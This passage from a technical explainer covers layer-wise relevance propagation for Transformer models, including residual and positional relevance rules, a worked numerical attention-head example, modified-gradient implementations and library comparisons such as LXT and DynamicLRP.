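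$$R(x_j) = \frac{x_j}{x_j + y_j} R_j, \qquad R(y_j) = \frac{y_j}{x_j + y_j} R_j.$$

If the skip connection has a value of 3 and the attention path a value of 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. Only the attention path's share can move to other tokens, so the split controls how far relevance spreads. If a quarter entered the attention path at every layer, only about 3% of the relevance would stay on the skip connections through 12 layers.

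The two paths can receive very large shares of relevance when their values have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues noticed that this can happen with activation functions such as GELU, which, unlike ReLU, produce negative values. In their example, one path carries $e^a$ and the other $1 - e^a$. With $a = 5$, the values are 148.4 and −147.4, which add up to 1. If the resulting neuron has relevance 1, the paths receive 148.4 and −147.4. Relevance is conserved, but each share is more than a hundred times larger in magnitude than the total.

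They fix the explosion by applying the normalisation they use for matrix products to the total relevance on each path. For this neuron alone, the shares become 0.502 and 0.498. This also removes the sign, so the attention path now gets positive relevance even though its contribution had the opposite sign to the neuron's value.

The normalisation also limits only each path's total relevance, which Chefer and colleagues prove stays between zero and the incoming relevance. The scores of single neurons have no such limit. Suppose one neuron adds 10 from the skip connection and −9.9 from the attention path, another adds −9.9 and 10 in the same order, and each has relevance 1. The skip connection then receives scores of 100 and −99, and the attention path receives −99 and 100. Each path already sums to 1, so the normalisation multiplies every score by 1 and leaves the large values unchanged.

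Voita and colleagues also apply their expansion to the residual addition, but it changes nothing because addition is already linear. Both derivatives are 1, the constant is zero, and the terms are $x_j$ and $y_j$. The αβ-rule prevents the explosion by discarding the negative term. But when both values are negative, no positive term is left to receive the relevance, so the formula divides zero by zero and an implementation needs a further convention.

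Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, use absolute values instead, so the skipped path receives $|x_j| / (|x_j| + |y_j|)$ of the relevance. The table shows how one unit of relevance is divided under each rule, with the skipped path first.

| Skipped path | Attention path | Signed shares (ε-rule) | Positive terms only | Absolute values |
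|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 and −2 | 1 and 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| 3 | −2.9 | 30 and −29 | 1 and 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| 3 | −2.99 | 300 and −299 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | Undefined | 0.75 and 0.25 |

Otsuki and colleagues tested their rule on ResNet50, an image classifier with residual connections. They inserted and deleted pixels in order of relevance and combined the results into one score, where higher is better. Splitting relevance by absolute values scored 0.545, and splitting it equally scored 0.517. Sending all of it through the processing layers wherever the skip connection left its input unchanged scored 0.510. These gaps are modest compared with the 0.134 gained by rounding the final heatmap to a few levels, a step unrelated to residual connections. Otsuki and colleagues leave Transformers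 to future work.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports a problem at the input of a residual block, where the relevance scores from the two paths are added together. If the scores differ greatly in scale, adding them directly leaves visible artefacts in the heatmap, so the method normalises them first.

For AttnLRP, the plain signed split is safer than it appears in the table. Relevance explodes only when a neuron's value is close to zero but its relevance is not. AttnLRP's relevance is always the neuron's value times a modified gradient $c$, so a sum of 0.1 carries relevance of $0.1c$, and the two paths receive $3c$ and $-2.9c$ without any division. The signed split becomes dangerous after a rule that breaks this proportion, such as one that spreads a constant over neurons with a value of zero.

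### How models encode position

Without extra information, attention treats a text as an unordered set of tokens. Models supply the order in several ways.

A *learned* encoding stores a trained vector $P_i$ for each position and adds it to the token's embedding $E_i$, so the first layer receives $E_i + P_i$. A *sinusoidal* encoding also adds a vector, but computes its entries from fixed waves of different frequencies:

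$$P_i[2d] = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2d/D}}\right), \qquad P_i[2d+1] = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2d/D}}\right),$$

where $D$ is the length of the embedding.

*Rotary* encoding, the choice in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, adds nothing to the embeddings. In every attention layer, it takes the entries of each query and key in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position $t$ meets a key at position $s$, only the difference between the two rotations matters:

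$$(\rho_t q_t) \cdot (\rho_s k_s) = q_t \cdot (\rho_{s-t} \, k_s),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the rotation matrix for position $t$. The score then depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. A fourth method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by an amount proportional to that distance.

### The case for positional relevance

The rules so far do not give position its own relevance score. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that this omission breaks conservation and discards a distinct kind of relevance, tied to structure and order. They redefine the input as a set of token-position pairs and collect the relevance of position separately in every layer.

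For learned and sinusoidal encodings, they apply the ε-rule to the sum:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon} \, R(E_i + P_i),$$

calculated separately for each neuron. An embedding value of 3 and a position value of 1 would divide a relevance of 8 into 6 and 2. The split works exactly as at a residual connection, with the same risk when the two values nearly cancel.

For rotary encoding, they treat the rotation matrix as one factor of a product and apply AttnLRP's halving rule. The rotation at position $i$ receives half of the relevance of the rotated query and half of that of the rotated key:

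$$R(\rho_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\rho_i q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\rho_i k_i).$$

A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its embedding's relevance and the positive parts of its positional relevance from all layers. The rotary rule only works with methods that send relevance to queries and keys, so it can't be used with frozen attention.

Conservation depends on how a method handles position encodings. Relevance is lost if the method separates the embedding $E_i$ from the position encoding $P_i$ and discards the relevance assigned to $P_i$. Ali and colleagues took the sum of the two as the input, so each token's score included the contribution of its position. With rotary encoding, a method can also conserve the total by treating the rotations as fixed matrices and passing all the relevance on to the queries and keys.

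The proof for the new rotary rule also has a gap. It assumes that the standard rules already pass all the relevance to the embeddings, but it is meant to show that the embeddings and positions together hold that same amount. Both can be true only if the positional relevance sums to zero. In any case, a final score that drops negative parts does not conserve relevance.

To show that existing rules can fail, Bakish and colleagues construct a small ALiBi model whose query, key and value weights are all zero, leaving only a bias in the values. They call standard rules unfaithful here because the rules give every token zero relevance although the output is not zero. But the output does not depend on the tokens, so zero is a defensible measure of how much each token mattered. The calculation also leaves out the softmax. With it, the attention weights would sum to 1 and the output would equal the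 value bias at every position, so it would not depend on position either.

Another problem with their ALiBi rule is that it splits the relevance of the distance $i - j$ between the two position numbers in proportion to $i$ and $-j$. Positions 100 and 99 therefore receive 100 and −99 times that relevance, while positions 2 and 1 receive 2 and −1 times, even though ALiBi treats both pairs identically.

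### What the experiments found

Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP's scores, the scores of position alone, and the combination of the two. The table gives results for restoring tokens to a blank text, starting with the most relevant. Confidence is the area under the curve of the model's confidence (higher is better), and error is the area under the curve of the squared change in its output (lower is better).

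| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Confidence | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Error | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | Confidence | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | Error | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | Confidence | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Error | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
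| LLaMA 3-8B, next token | Confidence | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | Error | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

The combined scores beat AttnLRP in every row, though often only slightly. The paper's 51.41% reduction in error for Tiny-LLaMA came from the position-only scores; the combined scores reduced the error by 39%. When the researchers instead removed the least relevant tokens first, the combined scores did slightly worse than AttnLRP on that model, with an error of 4.082 against 4.030.

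They also tested three sizes of DeiT, an image Transformer that divides a picture into patches. Position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one. Heatmaps of positional relevance tended to cover a whole animal, while AttnLRP picked out a few patches. When the researchers used the heatmaps to separate objects from their background, the average overlap with the correct outline rose from 52.85% to 55.92% for the tiny model, and by less than two points for the others. The combined method also did better when the least relevant patches were masked first, by an average of 3.97 points for the predicted class. When the most relevant patches were masked first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons.

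It is less clear that position explains the gains in the language models. Under the rotary rule, a token's "positional" relevance is half of the relevance of its rotated query and key, which depend on the token's content as much as on its position. The position-only scores could do well because they collect evidence from every attention layer about which tokens influenced attention. Dropping negative values at each layer also matters, since without that step the combined method's confidence score on LLaMA 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. A fairer test would collect the queries' and keys' relevance in the same way without calling it positional.

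### Whether position is an input

A model can depend on word order, which is the only difference between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". For learned and sinusoidal encodings, a separate score for position is easy to define because the position vector is added to the word vector, so a researcher can replace it without changing the word.

Rotary encoding rotates the query and key instead of adding a position term. *Deconstructing Positional Information* describes this structure as multiplicative, with position and content interacting directly in the attention score. The halving rule measures each factor from zero, but a rotation matrix of zeros would erase the query. The natural baseline for "no position" is a rotation by zero degrees, which leaves the query unchanged. Suppose the score for a query and key is 1.0 without rotation and 0.9 with it. Position lowered the score by 0.1, yet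 repeated halving assigns the two rotations a combined relevance of +0.45. The effect also depends on the distance between the two tokens, so assigning it to either position alone is arbitrary.

How to treat position encodings depends on what the reader wants to know. It makes sense to hold position fixed, as part of the computation, when finding out which words a model relied on. If the reader wants to know whether word order mattered, position needs its own score, preferably checked by moving the words. Bakish and colleagues add the word and position scores together. The combined score for each token may predict the effect of deleting it slightly better, but it no longer shows whether the word or its position was responsible.

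## One small attention head worked through with numbers

A head that attends to two tokens is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose it is in a translation model and passes information from the source sentence to the translation. The query then comes from a token of the translation (the target token), and the keys and values come from two source tokens. The query is (1, 1), and the keys already include the scaling by $1/\sqrt{d_k}$.

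| | Key | Value | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source token 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$ = 0.881 |
| Source token 2 | (3, −3) | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | $1/(e^2 + 1)$ = 0.119 |

The output is 0.881 × 3 + 0.119 × 1 = 2.762, and this is the relevance to distribute. Equal weights would give 2, so weighting the first token more heavily adds 0.762. The figures below come from unrounded values, so the last digit of a sum is sometimes off by one.

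### Frozen attention and gradient × input

With the attention weights frozen, the head is a linear layer with coefficients 0.881 and 0.119. The first value receives a relevance of 2.642 and the second receives 0.119. The query and both keys receive zero, and the relevances sum exactly to the head's output.

Gradient × input gives the values the same amounts, because the derivative of the output with respect to each value is its weight. It also follows the path through the scores. Raising the first score by a small amount changes the output at the rate

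$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial e_1} = a_1 a_2 (v_1 - v_2) = 0.881 \times 0.119 \times 2 = 0.210,$$

and raising the second score changes it at the rate −0.210. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the query and keys:

- The query's gradient is 0.210 × (1, 1) − 0.210 × (3, −3) = (−0.420, 0.840). Multiplying by the query and adding the two entries gives 0.420.
- The first key's gradient is (0.210, 0.210), which also gives 0.420.
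- The second key's gradient is (−0.210, −0.210). Its entries get −0.630 and 0.630, which cancel.

The total is 3.602, which is 0.840 too much. The conservation equation of Ali and colleagues predicts this excess. Under the attention weights, the scores average 1.762, the values average 2.762, and their products average 5.285. The covariance of scores and values is therefore 5.285 − 1.762 × 2.762 = 0.420, and the excess is twice that.

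### AttnLRP

AttnLRP first halves each term of the weighted sum. The values get 1.321 and 0.060, and so do the weights, which together hold 1.381. The softmax rule gives the first score

$$R(e_1) = 2 \times (1.321 - 0.881 \times 1.381) = 0.210$$

and the second score nothing, because it multiplies by a score of zero. The remaining 1.171 stays in the constant term. The first score's 0.210 then splits equally, so the query and the first key get 0.105 each.

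AttnLRP and gradient × input use the same softmax derivative, but AttnLRP halves relevance at each product. Its scores are therefore fixed fractions of the gradient × input scores, half for the values and a quarter for the query and keys.

Readers can recompute this pass with LXT, the library for AttnLRP. Its replacements for standard PyTorch functions give the same outputs in the forward pass but apply relevance rules in the backward pass. This head needs only two of them, one for matrix multiplication and one for the softmax. The backward pass starts by setting the output's relevance equal to its value.

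Two ways of computing AttnLRP differ slightly on the second key. If the code divides relevance by the score, as the ε-rule is written, a score with zero relevance passes zero to both entries of the key. If the code uses the modified gradient, which involves no division, the entries get −0.157 and 0.157. The key's total is zero either way, but the layers below start from different relevance values for the individual entries.

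### Halving with a spread constant

The fourth recipe halves both products as AttnLRP does, but uses the softmax rule of Voita and colleagues. Each term in the table is the spread constant of ¼ plus a linear term. The linear term for the first score is 0.210 for the larger weight and −0.210 for the smaller one, and the linear term for the second score is zero.

| | Relevance of the weight | Term for score 1 | Term for score 2 | Goes to score 1 | Goes to score 2 |
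|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.881 | 1.321 | 0.460 | 0.250 | 0.856 | 0.465 |
| Weight 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.250 | 0.008 | 0.051 |
| Sum | 1.381 | | | 0.864 | 0.517 |

The second score now has a relevance of 0.517, all of it from the spread constant. Its relevance would be 0.585 under the broader definition of the constant that Achtibat and colleagues use.

What happens next depends on the rule for the query-key product. The second score is the sum of 3 and −3. The ε-rule with ε = 10⁻⁶ gives the first of these terms

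$$\frac{3}{0 + 10^{-6}} \times 0.517 \approx 1{,}550{,}000,$$

and it gives the other term the same amount with a minus sign. After halving, the query and the second key each have one entry near 775,000 and another near −775,000. (The published formula puts $2e + \varepsilon$ in the denominator, a simplification that assumes ε is much smaller than the score. Here the score is zero, so that formula gives each factor the full 1,550,000.) The two terms cancel, so the 0.517 disappears and the total falls to 2.245.

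Both large numbers still belong to the same token, so the token's total doesn't explode here. In a deeper model, an attention layer further down can send the two parts to different tokens, and then the totals explode too. The large numbers also reduce precision. Near 1,550,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.125 apart, more than the entire relevance that AttnLRP gives the query, and neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8,192 apart.

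A small nonzero score also causes trouble. If the second key were (3, −2.99), its score would be 0.01 and the two terms would get about 154 and −154, each more than fifty times the head's output in magnitude.

The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 avoids this. It ignores the −3 term and gives the whole 0.517 to the term with value 3. The query and the second key each get 0.258 from this score, and the query and the first key each get 0.432 from the other, so the total is again 2.762.

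### Leaving out the halving

Voita and colleagues apply the αβ-rule to each factor without halving the relevance. The values get 2.642 and 0.119, and the weights get the same amounts, so the total doubles to 5.523. Their softmax rule conserves the weights' 2.762 and splits it into 1.728 and 1.033. At the query-key product, the query gets 2.762 and the keys together get 2.762. Before any renormalisation, the total relevance has grown from 2.762 to 8.285.

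| Recipe | Query | Key 1 | Key 2 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.642 | 0.119 | – | 2.762 |
| Gradient × input | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0 | 2.642 | 0.119 | – | 3.602 |
| AttnLRP | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0 | 1.321 | 0.060 | 1.171 | 2.762 |
| Halving, spread constant, αβ-rule | 0.690 | 0.432 | 0.258 | 1.321 | 0.060 | – | 2.762 |
| The same without halving | 2.762 | 1.728 | 1.033 | 2.642 | 0.119 | – | 8.285 |

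### What each token receives

A source token's total is the relevance of its key plus that of its value. The target token has only the query.

| Recipe | Target token | Source token 1 | Source token 2 | Sum over tokens | Target token's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0 | 2.642 | 0.119 | 2.762 | 0% |
| Gradient × input | 0.420 | 3.062 | 0.119 | 3.602 | 12% |
| AttnLRP | 0.105 | 1.426 | 0.060 | 1.591 | 7% |
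| Halving, spread constant, αβ-rule | 0.690 | 1.753 | 0.318 | 2.762 | 25% |
| The same without halving | 2.762 | 4.371 | 1.152 | 8.285 | 33% |

Every recipe ranks source token 1 first, so a heatmap would highlight the same token each time even though the sums range from 1.591 to 8.285. *HiLRP* reports the same problem in whole image models. It extended AttnLRP to five vision Transformers that reduce their resolution in stages, using raw gradients where no rule existed, and the relevance either collapsed to zero or grew several times over. Even a map that sums to zero has a highest point, so the maps still located objects well.

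The target token's share varies much more, from zero to a third. This matters for Voita and colleagues, who wanted to compare the influence of the source sentence with that of the translation so far. In the last two rows, the share doesn't depend on the numbers in this head. If the softmax rule conserves relevance and both products halve it, the query always gets a quarter. Without halving, the query, the keys and the values get a third each. So a head that ignores its query would give the target token the same share as one that depends on it completely. The source and target shares for a whole model can still vary, because relevance also divides at the residual connections and in other layers.

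Setting one input at a time to zero gives a rough check on these relevance scores. Setting the query to zero makes both attention scores zero and lowers the output by 0.762, to 2. Setting the first key to zero has the same effect. Setting the second key to zero changes nothing, because its attention score was already zero. Frozen attention therefore misses the effect of the query and the first key. Gradient × input gives each of them a relevance of 0.420 and AttnLRP gives each 0.105, both less than the measured change of 0.762. The spread constant gives relevance to the second key, although setting that key to zero has no effect.

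Masking source token 1, so that the head can't attend to it, lowers the output to 1. Masking source token 2 sends all the attention to the first token and raises the output to 3. By this measure, which You and colleagues used on BERT, source token 2 lowers the output by 0.238, yet all five recipes give it positive relevance. With the weights held fixed, its value does add 0.119 to the sum. But it also takes attention away from source token 1, which has a larger value, and none of the recipes captures that effect here. Gradient × input and AttnLRP have a negative slope for source token 2's score, but they multiply that slope by zero.

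### When the two values are equal

If the second value changes from 1 to 3 and everything else stays the same, all the values are 3. The attention weights sum to 1, so the output is 3 wherever the head attends. Changing the query or the keys doesn't affect the output, and a propagation rule consistent with this should give them no relevance.

| Recipe | Values | Query | Keys | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
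| Frozen attention | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Halving, spread constant, αβ-rule | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – | 3 |
| The same without halving | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | 9 |

The first three recipes pass. Frozen attention passes trivially because it assigns zero relevance to the query and keys in every head, including the original one, where they did matter. Gradient × input passes because the slope $a_1 a_2 (v_1 - v_2)$ is zero. Here it also conserves relevance, which it usually does not. AttnLRP uses the same slope, so it assigns zero relevance to both scores.

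Both versions with a spread constant fail. The halved version assigns half of the output to a query and keys that cannot influence it, and the unhalved version assigns them 6, twice the output. The identity rule would also fail, because it passes each weight's relevance unchanged to its score.

AttnLRP passes but loses half the relevance. It first splits the output's relevance of 3 equally between the attention weights and the values. The softmax rule then assigns none of the weights' 1.5 to the scores, because they have no effect, and the constant absorbs all of it. The source tokens therefore receive a total of only 1.5, although the output came entirely from their values. If a residual connection alongside this head also carried a relevance of 3, it would pass on the full amount, and the explanation would rate the attention path half as important as the residual path although the two contributed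 equally.

In a real head the values are vectors, and they can differ even when the attention weights don't affect the explained output. Suppose the explained output is the sum of the head's two output components, and the value vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3). The head's output vector changes with the attention weights, but the sum is always 3. Gradient × input and AttnLRP again assign zero relevance to the query and keys, because they use each token's effect on the explained output, which is the same for both tokens. Both versions with a spread constant fail in the same way as before.

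## Running the procedure on a whole model and checking its sums

Explaining a whole model takes one forward pass, which stores the activations, and one backward pass, which applies the rules from the output down. For a language model the steps are:

1. Convert the prompt to tokens and look up their embeddings. The backward pass has to end at the embeddings, because token numbers are integers and have no gradient.
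2. Replace the operations that need a special rule, such as attention, normalisation and activation functions.
3. Run the forward pass and choose the quantity to explain.
4. Run the backward pass from that quantity to the embeddings.
5. Add up the relevance of the entries in each embedding, which gives one score per token.

### Choosing the quantity

Propagation usually starts from the logit of the token that the model predicted, but any other token's logit works too. Achtibat and colleagues handled answers of several tokens differently for each model. Flan-T5 usually gives its answer directly, so they explained only the first answer token. Mixtral 8x7b writes full sentences, so they located the answer tokens, computed a heatmap for each and added the heatmaps. A single backward pass from the sum of those logits gives the same result, because the relevance scores depend linearly on the starting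 relevance. In a model that takes its own output as input, part of this relevance falls on earlier answer tokens instead of the prompt.

Subtracting one logit from another cancels whatever raises both equally. This is useful for GPT-2, whose logits are mostly negative, according to LXT's *Quickstart*. Training does not fix the overall level of the logits, because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. If the winning logit is −100, a method that conserves relevance has to distribute −100, and tokens that favour the prediction can get negative scores. LXT's remedy is to start the backward pass with 1 at the chosen logit and $-1/N$ at every other logit, where $N$ is the vocabulary size. This explains roughly the chosen logit minus the average logit. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, lowering every logit by 100 changes this difference by only 0.002. LXT's developers report that this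 works well but have not benchmarked it.

### Leaving out the final softmax

Explaining the probability $p_c$ of a token instead of its logit $z_c$ would also give a contrast with other tokens. The gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1 - p_c) \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c} \nabla z_k \Big).$$

The bracket compares the chosen logit with the probability-weighted average of its competitors. When the chosen token's probability is 0.999, the factor in front is about 0.001, so almost no relevance reaches the logits. The softmax in attention saturates in the same way, but there the value path still carries half the relevance. The final softmax has no such path, so Achtibat and colleagues always removed it. Using a difference of logits keeps the contrast with competitors and avoids the shrinking factor.

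### Models with an encoder and a decoder

In a translation Transformer, an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. Each decoder layer contains a cross-attention block, which takes its queries from the translation so far and its keys and values from the encoder's final output. The backward pass starts at the top of the decoder, and at every decoder layer, some relevance moves through cross-attention into the encoder.

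Suppose a decoder has three layers, starts with a relevance of 1, and each layer sends 30% of the relevance it receives to the encoder. The encoder gets 0.3, then 0.21, then 0.147, for a total of 0.657, and the remaining 0.343 goes to the translation generated so far. These two totals are the source and target contributions that Voita and colleagues compare.

All three amounts must be added at the encoder's output before relevance continues down through the encoder. Automatic differentiation handles this, but hand-written code must finish the lowest decoder layer before starting on the encoder. With frozen attention, relevance enters the encoder only through the values, while AttnLRP also sends some through the keys.

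### Relevance from a modified gradient

One way to implement the rules is to replace each layer's backward step. For a linear layer, LXT can divide the incoming relevance by the layer's output, pass the result through the ordinary gradient step, and multiply by the input.

A shorter implementation changes only the non-linear operations. PyTorch's `detach` function returns the same numbers but blocks the gradient. If the code detaches the right terms, ordinary gradient × input gives the relevance scores. Ali and colleagues published this trick for frozen attention and LayerNorm. Arras and colleagues extended the trick to AttnLRP and proved that it reproduces each rule.

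```
# Frozen attention
out = detach(weights) @ values

# Frozen normaliser (LayerNorm)
y = scale * (x - mean(x)) / detach(sqrt(var(x) + eps)) + shift

# Halved product
product = a * b
out = 0.5 * product + detach(0.5 * product)

# Activation function g
y = x * detach(g(x) / x)     # set y = 0 where x = 0
```

The forward pass computes the same values in all four cases. Linear layers and the softmax in AttnLRP need no change, because gradient × input already gives the right rule for both.

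The proof for the halved product is short. Let $c$ be the derivative of the explained quantity with respect to `out`, so that $R_{\text{out}} = abc$. The gradient passes through only one of the two halves, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}bc$. Multiplying by the input gives

$$R_a = a \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} b c = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{out}},$$

and the same steps give $R_b = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\text{out}}$. In an attention head, each weight takes part in one product for every component $p$ of the value vector. With $c_{tp} = R(o_{tp})/o_{tp}$, adding these products gives

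$$R(a_{ts}) = \sum_p a_{ts} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} v_{sp} \, c_{tp} = \sum_p \frac{a_{ts} v_{sp}}{2 o_{tp}} R(o_{tp}),$$

which is the halving rule with ε = 0.

It is easy to forget to apply LRP to the activation function. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations, including Ali's, omitted this step. For SiLU, the activation in Llama models, $g(x)$ equals $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$, so the code can detach the sigmoid and avoid dividing by $x$.

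The two programming styles also begin and end differently, as the examples in LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* show. Explicit code starts the backward pass with the value of the logit and reads the final relevance directly from the place where PyTorch stores gradients. Gradient-based code starts with 1 and multiplies the resulting gradient by the embeddings. Mixing the two styles gives wrong scores without an error message.

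### Libraries

Arras and colleagues' library, LRPx, uses the modified gradient. They compared its AttnLRP with LXT's on 1,000 sentences and two types of graphics processor (GPU). LRPx's median speedup over LXT was 1.83 to 1.98 times on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT has since adopted the same approach, as its *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?* explains, so these figures are for a comparison with its older, explicit version. That version is still available and is useful for debugging.

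*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for LXT 2.1, lists Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision Transformers as supported. It also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

LXT needs separate patches for each family of models. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) try to avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches a rule to each basic operation in the computation graph. PyTorch records this graph during the forward pass to calculate gradients later.

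PyTorch's computation graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to both inputs, so PyTorch does not keep $a$ and $b$, but a relevance rule needs them to divide the relevance between the inputs. DynamicLRP postpones the division, leaves a placeholder that Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and searches further down the graph for stored values. It recomputes the missing inputs from those values and then divides the relevance.

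DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which cover 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes (99.92%) in the graphs of 15 text, image and audio models. Of the 25 missing nodes, 24 belong to Mamba, a language model without attention. Coverage means only that an operation has a rule. Lee and Millan Arias tested the resulting scores on four models. Their rule for addition also shares relevance by absolute values, so it differs from AttnLRP's signed split at residual connections.

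| Image model | Software | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B-16 | AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG16 | Zennit, a general LRP library | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |

DynamicLRP used about 65% more memory in both comparisons because it keeps the whole graph. It was faster on the vision Transformer, but it skipped the softmax there, which may explain part of the speedup. Lee and Millan Arias consider it practical for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which are far smaller than current leading models.

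### Time and memory

Relevance propagation is fast because it needs one backward pass regardless of the number of tokens, while a method that removes tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for each. Detaching terms also leaves fewer paths for the gradient to follow. On short film reviews, Ali and colleagues measured an average of 0.017 seconds for gradient × input and 0.012 seconds with attention and LayerNorm frozen.

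Memory is the main cost, because the backward pass needs activations from every layer. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of them and recomputes the others when needed, at the price of a second forward pass. Memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers. (Achtibat and colleagues say "logarithmic" at one point in their text, but their table and LXT's page both give the square root.)

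Long prompts can exceed the available memory even with checkpointing. On a machine with four 40 GB GPUs, Achtibat and colleagues could explain the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 at its full context of 4,096 tokens with a perturbation method, but not with LRP and checkpointing. Switching off gradients for the model's parameters saves memory without changing the explanation.

Checkpointing can also introduce an error. The Hugging Face library, which supplies many of these models, allowed checkpointing only in training mode when LXT's developers wrote their guide. Training mode normally switches on dropout, which sets random activations to zero. LXT's patch prevents this by setting the dropout rate to 0.

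### Low-precision arithmetic

Achtibat and colleagues ran everything in bfloat16, whose wide range prevents overflow, but stored Mixtral's linear weights in 4 bits. LXT recommends accumulating relevance in bfloat16 even when weights are quantised. Its examples convert the products of embeddings and gradients to 32-bit numbers before adding them into token scores.

Conservation checks need 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can hide an error of 0.05 in a logit of that size. Arras and colleagues found that numerical precision had almost no effect on their accuracy measures, but those measures depend mostly on which tokens score highest, not on whether the sums are exact.

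### Fused attention kernels

Attention weights use a lot of memory for long prompts. At 4,096 tokens, one head has 16.8 million of them, or about 34 MB in bfloat16, and the 32 heads in a single layer of LLaMA 2-7b need over 1 GB. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing all the weights by computing attention in small blocks. Achtibat and colleagues did not use a fused kernel because their explicit method needs access to the weights.

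With the modified gradient, the rules need no such access. The weights depend only on the queries and keys, so detaching both freezes attention. AttnLRP gives the values half of their gradient × input scores and the queries and keys a quarter, as in the small head worked out above. The code can apply these factors before the kernel runs:

```
def scale_gradient(x, c):
    return c * x + detach((1 - c) * x)

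# Frozen attention
out = fused_attention(detach(q), detach(k), v)

# AttnLRP
out = fused_attention(scale_gradient(q, 1/4),
                      scale_gradient(k, 1/4),
                      scale_gradient(v, 1/2))
```

Both versions give the same relevance as the separate rules, apart from rounding. They do not work for methods that need the relevance of the attention weights, such as Chefer's.

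### The γ-rule in vision Transformers

Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε-rule gave clean heatmaps for language models but noisy ones for vision Transformers. They attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network varies so erratically with the input that it resembles random noise. They suspect that language models suffer less because text consists of discrete tokens, but they did not test this.

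The γ-rule reduces noise by limiting how much opposite contributions can inflate each other. For example, if two contributions are 10 and −9, their sum is 1, and the ε-rule divides a relevance of 1 into shares of 10 and −9. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution becomes 12.5, the sum becomes 3.5, and the shares shrink to 3.57 and −2.57.

Achtibat and colleagues chose the rules by a grid search across layer types, scoring each combination by removing pixels in order of relevance. The best combination for AttnLRP used γ = 0.25 in convolutional layers, γ = 0.05 in linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for the projections inside attention. With frozen attention, changing from the ε-rule everywhere to the γ-rule raised the score on ViT-B-16 from 2.53 to 6.06. Using AttnLRP instead of frozen attention raised it only to 6.19, so the rule for linear layers mattered much more than the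 rule for attention.

The same values were best for two larger vision Transformers, but they may not suit other models or software. For ViT-B-16, Lee and Millan Arias settled on γ = 130 in convolutional layers and 0.001 in linear layers. LXT's tutorial tries 15 combinations and lets the user choose by eye. Choosing by eye is quick, but a removal test on separate images is safer because the eye favours heatmaps that look right over those that match the model.

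### Checking the sums

The simplest check is to compare the model's logits before and after patching. They should agree up to rounding, because every replacement leaves the forward pass unchanged. A larger difference points to a mistake in a formula or to active dropout. The two-token head from the previous section is a good test of the backward pass, since AttnLRP should assign a relevance of 0.105 to its query and 1.321 and 0.060 to its values.

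To check a whole model, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero, including the learned shifts in LayerNorm. This changes the model's predictions, so the check tests only the code. With frozen attention, the relevance of the input should then add up to the new logit. With AttnLRP, the sum still differs from the logit because the constant terms of the softmaxes inside attention absorb relevance. It is easier to run the check with frozen attention first and then switch on the AttnLRP rules.

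In BERT and GPT-2, the sum must also include the relevance assigned to the position vectors. If the code reads relevance only at the word embeddings, the total looks wrong even if every rule is correct.

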